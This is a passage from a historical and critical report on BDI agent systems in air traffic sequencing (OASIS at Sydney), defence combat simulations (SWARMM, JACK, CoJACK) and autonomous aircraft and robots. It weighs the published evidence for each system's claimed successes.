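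Computer scientists call this an any-time algorithm. A longer search can only improve the answer or leave it unchanged, and given enough time it reaches the best one. Deliberation in OASIS therefore could not delay a decision indefinitely, which had been an open problem for the shuttle system's meta-level plans. An early answer may still be poor, however. In a sudden rush, the search has more to do in less time, so much of the result could be little better than first come, first served. Ljungberg and Lucas accepted that some sequences would fall short of the best, but they did not report how often the search ran out of time or how much extra delay this caused.

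### When to keep a schedule

The sequencer needed a rule for when to abandon a schedule it had adopted. Rao and Georgeff distinguish three kinds of commitment. A blindly committed agent rejects any new belief or goal that conflicts with its intention. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and drops its intention if those beliefs imply that the intention has become impossible. An open-minded agent also drops its intention if its goals change.

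If the runway closed after the sequencer had scheduled an aircraft to land at 01:08, a blindly committed sequencer would keep the schedule, while a single-minded or open-minded one would drop it. If the runway stayed open but a passenger on another aircraft fell seriously ill, a single-minded sequencer would keep the schedule because it was still achievable. Only an open-minded one would respond to the new goal of landing the sick passenger first.

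Rao and Georgeff describe the OASIS sequencer as single-minded. It kept a schedule until it believed all the aircraft had landed in the planned order, or until it no longer believed the next aircraft could meet its scheduled time. If the wind changed but the aircraft could still land as planned, the sequencer did not search for a new order, even though a better one might now exist.

Keeping the existing schedule saved computing time, but it has another benefit in air traffic that may matter more. Pilots have already received instructions based on that schedule, and a new order could require several of them to reverse what they have just done. This would be some reason to keep the schedule even if a computer could find the best sequence instantly.

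The rule also depends on detecting important changes with little computation, because repeating the whole search to check whether a schedule still worked would save nothing. OASIS met this condition by having each aircraft's agent compare a few arrival times and call the sequencer only when it could not solve the problem itself.

Rao and Georgeff's rule does not cover emergencies or aircraft that appear unexpectedly. According to an undated project description, *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*, the system could fit in unexpected arrivals from nearby airports, respond to emergencies and quickly recalculate the sequence after a change of runway. The Flow Director could also reserve landing slots by hand. The working system must therefore have had ways to reopen a schedule beyond Rao and Georgeff's rule, some of which may have depended on the Flow Director.

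### Bold and cautious agents

Georgeff had helped test the value of commitment before OASIS reached the airport. He and David Kinny, also a researcher at the Institute, used a simplified form of the Tileworld, an artificial environment that Pollack and Ringuette had designed for comparing agents (*Introducing The Tileworld*, 1990). In the Tileworld, a simulated robot moves around a grid and earns points by filling holes with tiles. Holes appear and disappear while it works, at a rate the experimenter sets.

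Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared bold agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsidered after every step. They measured each agent's score as a share of the points available. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time rethinking plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because they could give up on a target that had disappeared or switch to a better one.

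Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* (1994) reported a larger test in a more complicated Tileworld. The agent now had to manage its fuel and build stockpiles of tiles, and it earned more for matching a tile's shape to the hole. Pollack combined 14 degrees of commitment with 11 rates of change and ran 51 trials of each combination, for a total of nearly 8,000. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed one interrupted itself whenever it noticed a change.

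The most committed agent scored higher on average at every rate of change, but its advantage was modest and was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. Commitment helped most at intermediate rates. When the world changed slowly, there was usually enough time to think, so avoiding unnecessary thought helped little. When it changed very fast, avoiding unnecessary thought helped more, but missing new opportunities also did more harm, and both agents failed at most of their tasks. Beyond a certain point, more commitment brought no further benefit.

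Pollack presented these results as a replication of Kinny and Georgeff's, and both found that commitment can help. In fast-changing worlds, however, Kinny and Georgeff found an advantage for caution and Pollack did not. One likely reason is that Pollack's committed agent was less strictly committed than a purely bold one. It normally ignored options that conflicted with its plans, but could consider those that looked important enough to trigger an override.

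The OASIS sequencer worked in much the same way, keeping its schedule but responding to certain events. The experiments support that general approach, but they cannot show that it was right for Sydney, because nobody appears to have measured where Sydney's traffic fell between the slow and fast extremes. The Tileworld also had a single agent that could change its plan without consulting anyone, whereas a new landing order at Sydney meant more work for the Flow Director and several pilots.

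### The trial on live radar

The first reported test of OASIS used simulated traffic. By August 1992, after two and a half years of development, the system could handle realistic samples of Sydney's peak traffic, with 65 aircraft arriving over three and a half hours. That average of fewer than 19 an hour is less than a third of the airport's best landing rate, but it would have been a severe test if only one poor runway combination had been available. Ljungberg and Lucas did not say which runways they simulated, how much delay OASIS saved or how its sequences compared with a Flow Director's.

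The parallel trial at the airport was a much better opportunity to measure these things. According to the undated project description, the prototype "successfully completed operational tests at Sydney airport in April 1995". The description, which appears to come from the developers, does not explain what counted as success. No measured results from the trial have been found.

Even with a full set of results, comparing predicted landing times with actual ones would not have been a fair test of OASIS. The aircraft were following the Flow Director's instructions, so a prediction could be wrong simply because the Flow Director had slowed the aircraft down. A fair test would have to use aircraft that the Flow Director left alone, or feed the real instructions into OASIS as they were issued.

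The airport had also just begun using parallel runways, in November 1994, according to the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation's *Systemic Investigation into Factors Underlying Air Safety Occurrences in Sydney Terminal Area* (1998), and kept the crossing runway for strong crosswinds. The 1992 design described a peak landing rate that depended on two intersecting runways. A comparison of delays before and after the trial would have had to separate the effect of the new runways from any effect of OASIS.

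| Version | Grade reached | Authority to act | What was measured | Who measured it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 prototype | Laboratory simulator | The Flow Director, under the design | Whether it could handle 65 arrivals | The builders | They developed it into the 1995 prototype |
| 1995 prototype | Parallel trial | The Flow Director; OASIS had none | No results found | Not found | No evidence of operational use |
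| HORIZON, the planned commercial version | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Release expected in late 1997; no installation found |

### What Sydney uses instead

The Institute intended HORIZON to suit any airport. Nothing found so far shows that Sydney or any other airport installed it. In 1999 Goss and Lucas, one of the builders, listed OASIS only as a prototype, and Lucas would surely have mentioned any operational use.

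No published explanation of the decision has turned up either. The Bureau's 1998 investigation, which followed three cases of aircraft coming too close together, shows that this was a difficult time to introduce anything new. Sydney's controllers had moved to a new tower and were learning a politically sensitive scheme for sharing aircraft noise between suburbs, and a national replacement for the whole air traffic control system was coming. More than half of the controllers interviewed named the amount and complexity of change as their main safety concern, and some distrusted management's motives for the changes. These pressures may have counted against OASIS, but they cannot be the full explanation, because Sydney later adopted a different sequencing program.

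That program is Maestro. In an online aviation forum thread comparing such tools, SM4 Pirate, apparently an Australian controller, wrote that Sydney, Brisbane and Melbourne were using Maestro (APP Radar and SM4 Pirate, 2005). An anonymous post is weak evidence, but Airservices Australia's *A-CDM Implementation in Australia* (2026) supports it, listing Maestro among the current sources of estimated arrival times. It is unclear when Sydney adopted Maestro or whether anyone tested it against OASIS.

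Ljungberg and Lucas knew about Maestro in 1992. The research arm of the French aviation authority had developed it as a conventional real-time program in Ada, and it was already in use at Orly airport near Paris. They acknowledged that it monitored each aircraft's progress but noted that it could plan for only one runway, whereas the Institute promoted OASIS as able to sequence aircraft for several at once. By 2005, Maestro could handle both crossing and parallel runways, according to a forum post by SM4 Pirate, which also called it "a bit cumbersome at times" but reasonably accurate. OASIS had evidently lost one of its main selling points over Maestro.

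Deciding when to revise a schedule is still a problem. In 2025 Airservices Australia introduced a shared system for planning departures at Sydney and three other airports. At Sydney, the times at which aircraft could expect permission to start their engines kept changing, and Airservices suspended the new procedures while it investigated. It traced part of the instability to the system giving equal priority to arrival estimates from Maestro and two other programs.

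## Simulated pilots and commanders in defence, 1992 to 2015

In defence simulations, BDI agents could fly virtual aircraft themselves, whereas OASIS could only advise the person directing real ones. Andrew Lucas of the OASIS team also worked on SWARMM, an air combat model for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO). Later projects used JACK, and one deliberately gave its agents human weaknesses.

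### Why analysts wanted artificial pilots

Defence organisations use simulation to compare equipment before they buy it, plan their forces, test command arrangements and train people. An analyst might want to know, for example, whether a longer-range radar would help a group of fighter aircraft. The analyst can calculate the radar's range from physics, but the outcome of a battle also depends on how the pilots use the extra warning. If the simulated pilots keep to tactics that suit the old radar, the new one may look like a waste of money.

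A study may need hundreds of runs, which makes it hard to rely on real pilots to fly the simulated aircraft. The simulated forces of the time also needed a lot of human help. *Intelligent Agents for Interactive Simulation Environments* (Tambe, Johnson and colleagues, 1995) described simulated American forces that could drive in formation or engage an enemy automatically, but people had to make the higher-level decisions, coordinate the units and step in when the automatic response was inadequate.

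Lucas and Goss had a similar complaint about ModSAF, an American program for generating simulated forces. They found it very useful, but it did not model human reasoning and could not easily model a team. They also argued that when simulated opponents have only a few responses, trainees quickly learn to predict the program instead of practising their military skills.

PACAUS, an earlier Australian air combat simulation, had its tactics written in FORTRAN, a conventional programming language. A tactic written this way can be spread across many conditions in the code. An analyst who wants pilots to break off an attack sooner may need a programmer to find all the relevant conditions and check that the change doesn't disrupt another tactic.

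### From two months to a day

Switching from FORTRAN rules to BDI plans reportedly cut the time needed to change a tactic from two months to less than a day, but it is unclear who first made this claim or how they measured it. Lucas and Goss wrote only that agents made tactics easy to set up and modify, and gave no times.

Some improvement is plausible because each plan in a BDI agent has its own triggering event and condition. An analyst can add a new way to evade a missile without rewriting the plans that call for evasion. The agent may still choose the new plan when the old one was better, so the analyst also has to test it with the agent's other plans. Comparing two months with a day is fair only if both figures include this testing and refer to changes of similar size.

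### Pilots in teams

SWARMM, the Smart Whole AiR Mission Model, ran on dMARS. It was in development by 1992, and Lucas and Goss call it the first application to use BDI agents in teams. Fighter pilots rarely work alone, so modelling each pilot separately would leave out much of what decides an air battle.

Lucas and Goss explain the difference between coordination and teamwork with an example from the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate by obeying signals and road rules. Drivers in a convoy also share a goal, so if one car breaks down, the other drivers have a reason to stop that strangers on the same road do not have.

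Each BDI agent drops its own intentions when they become impossible, which can disrupt a team. Suppose two simulated fighters are attacking a target from opposite sides and one runs low on fuel. It sensibly turns for home, but the other may continue an attack that needed two aircraft. Programmers can write a plan for that case, but Lucas and Goss cite an argument by Milind Tambe, an American agent researcher, that coordination plans prepared in advance are inflexible and fail in unanticipated situations. He wanted agents to have a general model of teamwork instead.

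Tidhar, Heinze and Selvestrel (1998), in *Flying Together: Modelling Air Mission Teams*, describe how SWARMM represented a team. Each team consisted of sub-teams and adopted an organisational structure that set out which sub-teams were responsible for which parts of the mission and which controlled and coordinated the others. In a group of four fighters, for example, one pair might attack while the leader of the other pair decides when all four withdraw. The best structure could depend on the mission and the situation, and the paper discusses how to reason about that choice. It also describes how the agents communicated under different control strategies.

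Military writers often describe an individual pilot's decision-making as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. These steps correspond fairly well to the parts of a BDI agent. Suppose radar shows an enemy aircraft turning. The agent records the turn as a belief (observe) and uses one of its plans to infer that an attack is beginning (orient). The interpreter then selects a defensive tactic (decide), and the agent starts to carry it out (act). Separating the steps helps an analyst tell whether a simulated pilot misread the situation or read it correctly and responded badly. The sources found for this report do not describe in detail how SWARMM divided a pilot's reasoning, or give the number of pilots it ran at once.

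SWARMM also led researchers to study how an agent could work out an opponent's intentions. This is harder than recognising a completed action, because the answer is useful only while the opponent is still carrying out the plan. By 1999 there was a concept demonstrator for air combat, but Lucas and Goss said it still had to be developed into a robust system. Goss and Adrian Pearce had also built a program that learned manoeuvres from flight simulator data and named them in real time as a pilot flew. Lucas and Goss took this as evidence that real-time recognition was feasible, but they did not report how often the program was right.

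### What the simulations informed

DSTO's next air model, BattleModel, was meant to be the basis for studying the capabilities of airborne early warning and control aircraft, which carry a large radar and direct other aircraft. Australia was acquiring such aircraft under Project Wedgetail. This links BDI simulation to a major purchase, but no evidence has turned up that a result from SWARMM or BattleModel changed what Australia bought. DSTO also commissioned a demonstrator for land battles.

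Lucas and Goss concluded that DSTO's applications had shown BDI agents to be "the most appropriate underpinning architecture" for representing human decisions. They reported no comparison with other architectures, which that conclusion would require. An obvious comparison was with TacAir-Soar, an American system built on Soar, which represents knowledge as rules. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in a 1997 exercise that ran continuously for 48 hours. The exercise is a stronger demonstration of continuous operation than anything found for SWARMM, though it does not prove that the simulated pilots behaved like real ones. The problems with the rule programs that DSTO wanted to replace may therefore have come more from how they were written than from the use of rules.

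### The move to JACK

*Light-Weight Intelligent Software Agents in Simulation*, by Busetta, Rönnquist and two colleagues, describes the earlier agent platforms as expensive, hard to use and difficult to connect to other software. All four worked for Agent Oriented Software, which was selling JACK as the replacement. They designed JACK mainly as a component for larger systems, since most defence organisations already had simulators that they could not afford to discard.

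JACK gave each agent a clock that could follow real or simulated time. An analyst could fast-forward to the critical part of a battle and then advance step by step. JACK could also record events and the messages between agents, so someone could later look for the cause of a strange decision. Several agents could share one process, which saved resources in simulations with many participants.

Version 1.2, released in October 1998, supported individual BDI agents, and the company planned tools for following the joint intentions of a team. Later versions added team-level plans. The team became an agent with its own beliefs and plans, and each step of a team plan went to a member filling a particular role. A programmer could then write "one pair attacks while the other covers" once, instead of dividing it between the plans of four pilots.

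DSTO used JACK in a land system that managed the collection of information about what an enemy might do. The system was meant to support commanders in operations, not just in simulation, but in 1999 it was still in development.

### Exchanging people and agents

Analysts sometimes want a person, rather than an agent, to play a role in a simulation. *Interchanging Agents and Humans in Military Simulation* (Heinze, Goss and colleagues, 2002) describes two systems that allowed this. Defence analysts used them to advise the Australian Defence Force on maritime surveillance and patrol. The design treated each role the same way whether a person or an agent would fill it, and left that choice until implementation.

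Heinze and colleagues found it easier to add people to a system designed for agents than to add agents to one designed for people. This is probably because an agent needs all its information as explicit data, which a programmer can then display on a screen. A simulator built for people may present some information only as a picture or a voice on the radio, which an agent cannot use without extra software. The finding rests on experience with two systems, not a measured comparison.

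This arrangement would have let researchers test agents against real pilots by giving both the same role and information and comparing their decisions. No results from such a test have been found.

### Adding human error with CoJACK

Ordinary JACK agents had perfect memories and needed no simulated time to think. In a simulation that advances one second at a time, an agent could do half an hour's worth of human reasoning in a single second. The UK Ministry of Defence funded CoJACK, an extension of JACK that limited these abilities. *CoJACK* (Ritter, Bittner and colleagues, 2012) explains how the extension worked.

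CoJACK gave each belief and intention an activation level, which depended on how recently the agent had used it and how relevant it was to current events. The agent retrieved items with low activation more slowly or not at all. It could also retrieve the wrong item, so a simulated commander might act on an enemy tank's outdated position or switch to an unexpected intention.

The settings came from ACT-R, an established computer model of human thought. In ACT-R's standard formula, an item that the agent used once, t seconds ago, has a base activation of

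B = c − d × ln(t)

where c is a constant and d is the rate of decay. With CoJACK's default values, c = 1.0 and d = 0.5, an item last used 100 seconds ago has an activation of 1.0 − 0.5 × 4.6, or −1.3. For a commander who feels threatened by the task, Ritter and colleagues changed the values to c = 0.85 and d = 0.6. The activation is then 0.85 − 0.6 × 4.6, or about −1.9, so the commander is more likely to forget the item. Random noise added to the activation makes the outcome differ from run to run.

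Ritter and colleagues called such influences moderators. They tested three: feeling challenged, feeling threatened and having a moderate dose of caffeine.

| Setting | Default | Caffeine | Challenged | Threatened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.3 | 0.285 | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| Constant (c) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| Decay rate (d) | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Basic action time, in seconds | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.045 | 0.065 |

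Psychologists have tested ACT-R's settings on many human tasks, but those tests do not automatically apply to CoJACK, which uses the settings for whole plans. CoJACK treats an intention as one item in memory even if its plan has 50 steps. If one programmer writes a tactic as a single long plan and another divides it into ten short ones, their simulated commanders will have different memory loads for the same tactic.

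### Forty tank battles

The test used dTank, a simple simulation of tank combat. Four CoJACK tanks fought four ordinary JACK tanks on empty ground five kilometres square until one side had lost all its tanks. Ritter and colleagues ran 40 battles for each type of commander. All the JACK and CoJACK commanders had the same plans, so any difference between them beyond chance should have come from CoJACK's changes to memory and timing.

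Default CoJACK commanders destroyed about 2.5 tanks per battle. They did slightly worse than ordinary JACK commanders, as the builders had intended, though the difference was only marginally reliable. Commanders simulated with caffeine and those simulated as challenged both did better than the default.

The threatened commanders were expected to destroy fewer tanks than the default commanders, but they did not. Ritter and colleagues suggested three possible explanations: chance, a mistake in how they had represented the feeling of threat, or the nature of the task. In dTank, reacting slightly more slowly may help a commander hit more often, because the target is closer by the time the commander shoots.

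Ritter and colleagues also varied the strength of each moderator and found another anomaly. As a moderator's effect shrinks towards zero, the commander should behave more like the default one. The challenged commander did not, and the researchers were still looking for the reason. This check was useful because it needs no data from real people and could be applied to any similar system.

They had explored fatigue in other work, but these battles did not test it. Other projects used CoJACK to study rules of engagement and the effect of fear and morale in a scenario with a roadside bomb. The team also demonstrated CoJACK with a tank ambush at the Combined Arms Tactical Trainer in Warminster, England. *CoJACK*, a product page from AOS, the company that makes JACK, presents the software as a way to mimic human emotions and behaviour. The tank battles do not support such a broad claim, because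 they compared programs only with other programs.

### What counts as a reliable simulated pilot

A simulated pilot has to behave as a trained pilot would, including making the same mistakes. BDI agents are most plausible where people follow standard procedures. Busetta and colleagues gave trained staff following standard operating procedures as an example of behaviour that suits the BDI model well. Analysts have less reason to trust the agents in situations that the procedures do not cover, which may be the situations they want to study when assessing a new weapon.

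Pilots can read the plans and spot a missing step or a tactic that no pilot would use. By 2012, JACK had diagrams that analysts could discuss with experts, and Ritter and colleagues said that its plans matched the way experts describe their own reasoning. However, people's descriptions of their decisions may differ from what they do under pressure, so a pilot could approve a plan that he would not follow in combat.

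Analysts also want repeatability. If they run the same battle with two different radars, they need to know that the radar caused any difference in the result. A pilot who always responds in the same way makes this easy, but is a predictable opponent for trainees. Evertsz, Ritter and colleagues (2008) reported in *CoJACK*, an earlier paper on the system, that it produced variation in a "principled and repeatable fashion". Because of the variation, analysts still have to average over many runs, and halving the random error takes four times as many.

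Comparison with recorded human behaviour is the strongest check on these simulations, but this literature contains very few such comparisons. Ritter and colleagues cite a 1997 thesis by Poncelin de Raucourt that compared a simulation called Ironside with diary reports from the Battle of Medenine in 1943. Each anti-tank crew destroyed roughly the same number of tanks in the simulation, but the numbers differed significantly between crews in the diaries. An analyst who looked only at the total could have missed this difference. Ironside was not a BDI system, however, and no comparable test of SWARMM, BattleModel or CoJACK against real pilots or commanders has been found.

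| System | Grade reached | Authority to act | What was measured | Who measured it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWARMM | High-fidelity simulator | Agents flew simulated aircraft | No figures found | Not found | DSTO went on to develop BattleModel |
| BattleModel | High-fidelity simulator | Agents acted inside the simulation | No figures found | Not found | Intended for Project Wedgetail; later history not found |
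| Maritime patrol simulations | High-fidelity simulator, in use by analysts | People or agents, inside the simulation | Experience of design effort, without figures | The builders | In use by 2002; later history not found |
| CoJACK | Laboratory simulator, plus a demonstration at an army trainer | Agents commanded simulated tanks | Tanks destroyed in 40 battles per setting | The builders | AOS offers it as a product |

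### From a simulated cockpit to a real one

Years of simulated flying are only partial evidence that an agent could fly a real aircraft. Long runs can expose software crashes, plans that never trigger and pairs of plans that interfere with each other.

Sensing carries over less well from simulation to real use. A simulator can give an agent the exact position and type of every aircraft in range, while a real radar may lose a target, show one that isn't there or report one aircraft as two. Programmers can add such errors to a simulation, but only the kinds they have thought of. A plan library that works well with accurate data may have no plans for checking whether a radar report is wrong.

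Mistakes also have different consequences in simulation. A simulated pilot who flies into a hill ruins one run, and the analyst can fix the plan and start again. But if the simulated pilots consistently misuse a new radar, the study may lead to a bad purchase, with no crash to alert anyone to the error.

A simulated pilot may need qualities that would be faults in an aircraft's real control software, such as forgetting where another aircraft is. Ritter and colleagues found it "quite acceptable" that CoJACK commanders destroyed fewer tanks than ordinary JACK ones, because people are slower and make more errors.

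JACK's adjustable clock also makes timing results hard to transfer to real aircraft. If the simulation slows down while an agent works through its plans, the agent can win a battle with decisions that would have come too late in flight. Before using the same agent in an aircraft, an engineer would have to test it again in real time on the aircraft's own computer.

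## Agents that fly aircraft and drive robots, 1990 to 2015

A small aircraft in gusty air needs corrections many times a second, and a BDI agent is unsuited to making them. The shuttle version of PRS could spend up to a second on a single step without responding to anything else. This delay hardly mattered for slow changes in tank pressure, but it could bring down an aircraft. Engineers who put agents into real vehicles therefore left the steering to a conventional controller and gave the agent the slower job of choosing what the vehicle should do next.

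### An agent above an autopilot

In the usual design, the lower layer is an autopilot on an aircraft or a motion controller on a robot. It reads the sensors, keeps the vehicle stable and accepts commands such as "fly to this position at this height". The BDI agent in the layer above receives reports of position and speed, chooses a plan and sends the next command.

In *An Operational Driven Development Approach for Cognitive Agents in UAV Applications*, Reichel, Hochgeschwender and Voos describe a design from industry for teams of uncrewed aircraft that search for enemy air defences. Each aircraft already has a flight control unit, and the agent handles the mission. LAAS, a robotics laboratory in Toulouse, divided control of its robots in a similar way. According to *Mission Planning and Execution Control for Intervention Robots*, people prepared the mission at a ground station. On the robot,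 PRS interpreted the mission in a "decisional level" and controlled a "functional level" that handled movement and perception.

Separating the agent from the autopilot lets the agent take a few seconds to decide while the autopilot holds the last course. It also lets engineers add an agent to a vehicle that already works. However, the autopilot cannot check whether the agent's commands are sensible, so after a bad decision it may fly the aircraft steadily to the wrong place.

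### One decision on a ten-metre drive

Barros, Heringer and colleagues, in *An Agent-oriented Ground Vehicle's Automation using Jason Framework*, published the whole program for a very simple vehicle, so readers can follow a decision from start to finish. They fitted a remote-controlled vehicle with a GPS receiver and a microcontroller to run the motors, and wrote the agent in Jason. The agent had to drive to a given point and stop.

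1. The agent requests the vehicle's position, and the microcontroller sends back the GPS reading.
2. A separate movement program compares the reading with the destination. If the vehicle is inside the stopping area, the agent receives the belief "arrived".
3. The agent has the goal of moving and two plans for it. One applies when the agent believes it is "running": drive ahead, request the position again, and post the goal of moving again. The other applies when the agent believes both "running" and "arrived": delete the "running" belief and stop.
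4. The stop command travels to the microcontroller as a single character, and the microcontroller switches off the motors.
5. Nothing confirms that the vehicle has stopped.

As printed, this program should never stop the vehicle. "Running" is still true when the vehicle arrives, so both plans apply. By default, Jason uses the first applicable plan in the program, which here is the plan for driving on. The vehicle did stop in the test, so the program used there presumably had a different plan order or selection rule.

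Barros and colleagues report one experiment, in which the vehicle drove ten metres with no obstacles and stopped inside its one-metre stopping area. They do not say whether they checked the final position with anything other than the GPS receiver the agent used to decide when to stop. One short drive is far too little evidence for their conclusion that the example proves the platform can automate any vehicle.

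### Tactics that a pilot assembles in flight

JACK had been used in defence simulation for several years when its makers proposed using it to control an aircraft that would accompany a human pilot. In *The automated wingman*, Wallis, Rönnquist and colleagues (2002) said that an expert in air tactics could readily understand a BDI plan but still needed an experienced programmer to write one, and they wanted to remove that need.

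They proposed giving the pilot a set of ready-made tactical behaviours and events that the aircraft's sensors could detect. A pilot might combine "fly to that ridge", "if a radar detects you" and "turn back and report" into a single instruction. The uncrewed aircraft would carry it out while following "common-sense" behaviour, which would presumably include avoiding terrain.

This would give the pilot finer control than a fixed menu of missions, but the pilot would have to program during the flight, with no time to test the result. Pieces that were each correct could still go wrong together, for example if the instruction to turn back triggered at the same moment as a background rule for avoiding another aircraft. Wallis and colleagues called the work a first step. According to Barros and colleagues, it ran only in simulation, and no results from pilots using it have been found.

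The British defence company QinetiQ later tested a related idea in the air. *In-flight demo of multiple unmanned aircraft autonomy system* describes how the company converted a BAC 1-11, a twin-jet airliner, to stand in for an uncrewed aircraft. An operator gave general directions to this aircraft and a group of simulated ones. Software on board organised the group and operated the sensors and weapons in a simulated attack on a moving target. Nichols, a reporter for Flight Daily News, wrote that QinetiQ was a customer for JACK, but the account of the flight mentions only "agent-based reasoning software". The test is evidence that an operator and software could divide the work this way in flight, but it may not be evidence about BDI agents.

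### Forty minutes with the Codarra Avatar

In 2004 DSTO and Agent Oriented Software used a JACK agent to direct a real aircraft, the Codarra Avatar. The Avatar weighed 5 kilograms, and its crew launched it by hand and recovered it by parachute. *An Intelligent Agent Based Autonomous Mission Management System for UAVs* (Gunetti, 2011) gives it an endurance of about an hour on an electric motor and a payload of up to 1.5 kilograms. The agent ran on an HP iPAQ handheld computer, which Flight International described as linked to the flight control system.

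The Defence Science and Technology Organisation's *Australian DefenceScience* (2004) describes the flight, over an army range north of Melbourne in restricted airspace. Ground control flew the Avatar up to 122 metres and then engaged the autopilot and the agent. The prepared mission was to fly north for about a kilometre, turn round and come back. The agent then received two optional waypoints, about 500 metres to the east and west of the track, and a point at which it had to choose the one it could reach sooner.

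The agent's choice of direction depended on the wind, which it calculated by comparing the aircraft's movement through the air with its movement over the ground. If the Avatar flew at an airspeed of 15 metres per second and the wind blew from the west at 5, flying 500 metres east would take 25 seconds (500 / 20) and flying the same distance west would take 50 seconds (500 / 10). The agent would choose east, and the autopilot would make the turn.

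People had therefore fixed both destinations and the place where the decision would be made. Ground control handled the climb, the autopilot handled course and height, and the agent made one decision. The published accounts do not explain how the ground crew could take back control, or what the autopilot would have done if the handheld computer had failed.

The first flights totalled no more than 40 minutes, and no count of the flights or record of faults has been found. DSTO wrote that they "demonstrated absolutely" both agent control in flight and fully autonomous operation. The claim about agent control is fair, since the agent's choice changed the aircraft's course, but "fully autonomous" is too strong for a flight in which a human controlled the climb and the agent had two options. Gunetti describes an eleven-level scale of autonomy, where a level-one aircraft carries out a prepared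 mission and a level-two aircraft can switch between several prepared flight plans without help. He places the much larger Global Hawk of 2004 between these levels. Choosing between two prepared waypoints is not clearly above level two, although the Avatar did base its choice on a live estimate of the wind.

Andrew Lucas, by then managing director of Agent Oriented Software, said that a medium-sized uncrewed aircraft needed ten people to support it and that he looked forward to one operator controlling ten aircraft. That would be a hundredfold reduction in staff per aircraft, and a test in which one aircraft made one choice is almost no evidence of whether it is possible. Flight International reported that tests with two communicating aircraft would follow within a year, but no results from them have turned up.

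*Experiences with the design and implementation of an agent-based autonomous UAV controller* (Karim and Heinze, 2005) compared two designs for the Avatar, both written in JACK. One added a layer for mission control above the flight control system. The other followed the military model of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The preliminary finding was that this model of human decision-making was feasible and useful. Feasibility is a weak standard, however, and it is unclear which design chose the waypoint over the army range.

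### What ASTRAEA simulated and what it flew

ASTRAEA, a British research programme begun in 2006, aimed to let autonomous aircraft share civil airspace. Gunetti worked on it as a doctoral student at the University of Sheffield, a partner of Rolls-Royce. His agents were not BDI agents, because he built them with Soar, the rule-based architecture behind the simulated American pilots of 1997. They are still a useful comparison because he regarded the Avatar as the project closest to his own.

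Gunetti's first agents monitored an aircraft's engines for developing faults and chose a response, such as limiting the throttle. The system worked as a proof of concept but had no significant advantage over conventional technology. He attributed this to the task, because even a human pilot has only a few possible responses to an engine fault, which leaves an agent little to reason about. By the same argument, the Avatar didn't need an agent to choose between two waypoints, since a few lines of ordinary code could have compared the flying times.

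Gunetti then turned to managing a whole mission, which involves many more choices. One agent built a flight plan from a list of objectives, another adjusted it when circumstances changed, and a third converted the plan into autopilot commands. He tested this system only in simulation and left flight tests for later work.

Gunetti thought that Soar could offer more than JACK, but he presented this as an opinion and did not test the two against each other. Reichel and colleagues, writing from an industrial perspective, rejected Soar for its complex syntax, inflexible architecture, missing tools and weak support for teams. They preferred the BDI model but found that BDI languages were hard for the people who plan and fly missions to understand, so they built their agent with a graphical tool from another architecture, COGNET. Their finding counts against the claim by Wallis and colleagues, whose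 employer sold JACK, that experts can readily understand BDI plans. The two groups may disagree partly because a diagram of a plan is easier to read than its code. Neither group reported a test in which operators read plans and looked for errors.

Agent Oriented Software also took part in ASTRAEA directly. Shephard Media's *Landmark Demonstration of Unmanned Flight* reports a week of events in West Wales that combined the company's algorithms with those of larger companies, including BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce, in one simulator. A human mission commander and a pilot oversaw two simulated missions and controlled how much autonomy the aircraft had. This control was more flexible than the Avatar's, for which the accounts describe only the moment the crew engaged the agent. No figures have been found on how often the commander and pilot reduced the autonomy, which would have been a good measure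 of how much they trusted it.

ASTRAEA's target was flights in ordinary airspace by 2012, according to The Engineer's *UAV demonstration*. The programme later flew a real aircraft under automatic control, with two pilots in the cockpit to monitor it, but nothing found so far connects a BDI agent with that flight. In 2014 the programme was still working with the Civil Aviation Authority on how to certify such an aircraft, according to the Aerospace Technology Institute's *BAE Systems*. A regulator needs evidence about what an agent will do in situations that nobody has flown. Fisher, Jump and their co-authors tried to supply it by combining formal verification with flight simulation.

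### The robots of Toulouse

PRS lasted longer on the ground. On his home page, François Félix Ingrand describes OpenPRS as an open-source C version of PRS, descended from his earlier C-PRS, and says that it is "still running after almost 40 years".

On LAAS robots, PRS supervised modules that each did one kind of work, such as controlling the wheels or estimating the robot's position. PRS sent a module a request, and the module returned a report when it finished or when something interrupted it. The modules ran their own control loops, so PRS did not have to run as fast as motor control requires.

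Rackham, a guide robot at the Cité de l'Espace, a space museum in Toulouse, had the longest run found for a LAAS robot. Over nine stays of about 12 days each, LAAS counted 6,000 missions totalling 200 hours, and 66 kilometres of travel. A museum attendant was responsible for the robot, and the researchers were not there while it ran. Nobody at Sydney airport or on the Avatar project reported handing a system over to ordinary staff.

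The missions averaged only two minutes and 11 metres, and LAAS did not report how many failed or how often the attendant had to step in. The robot also changed between stays. LAAS planned to add new functions each time, and the project's paper, *Rackham*, describes improving the robot step by step after watching how the public used it. The record therefore shows a series of versions that each worked in public for a couple of weeks at a time, rather than one version running for years.

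It is also uncertain how much PRS contributed to Rackham's success. The software that supervised the robot is not named with the totals. It was probably PRS, which had that role in the laboratory's architecture, but even then a good share of the success would have come from the modules that kept the robot from bumping into visitors.

### A checker between PRS and the wheels

LAAS later added another program, the Requests and Replies Checker, between PRS and the modules. *Dependable execution control for autonomous robots* (Py and Ingrand, 2004) links the need for such control to the growing complexity of robots. Two plans can each be correct and still send requests that are dangerous together, such as extending an arm and driving through a doorway. Modules could also send requests directly to one another, and a safety rule inside a PRS plan would not cover those.

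The checker held a model of the states that the engineers considered acceptable. It compared each request with what the modules were already doing and could block a command that would break a rule. For example, the engineers might write a rule that the wheels must not turn while the arm is out.

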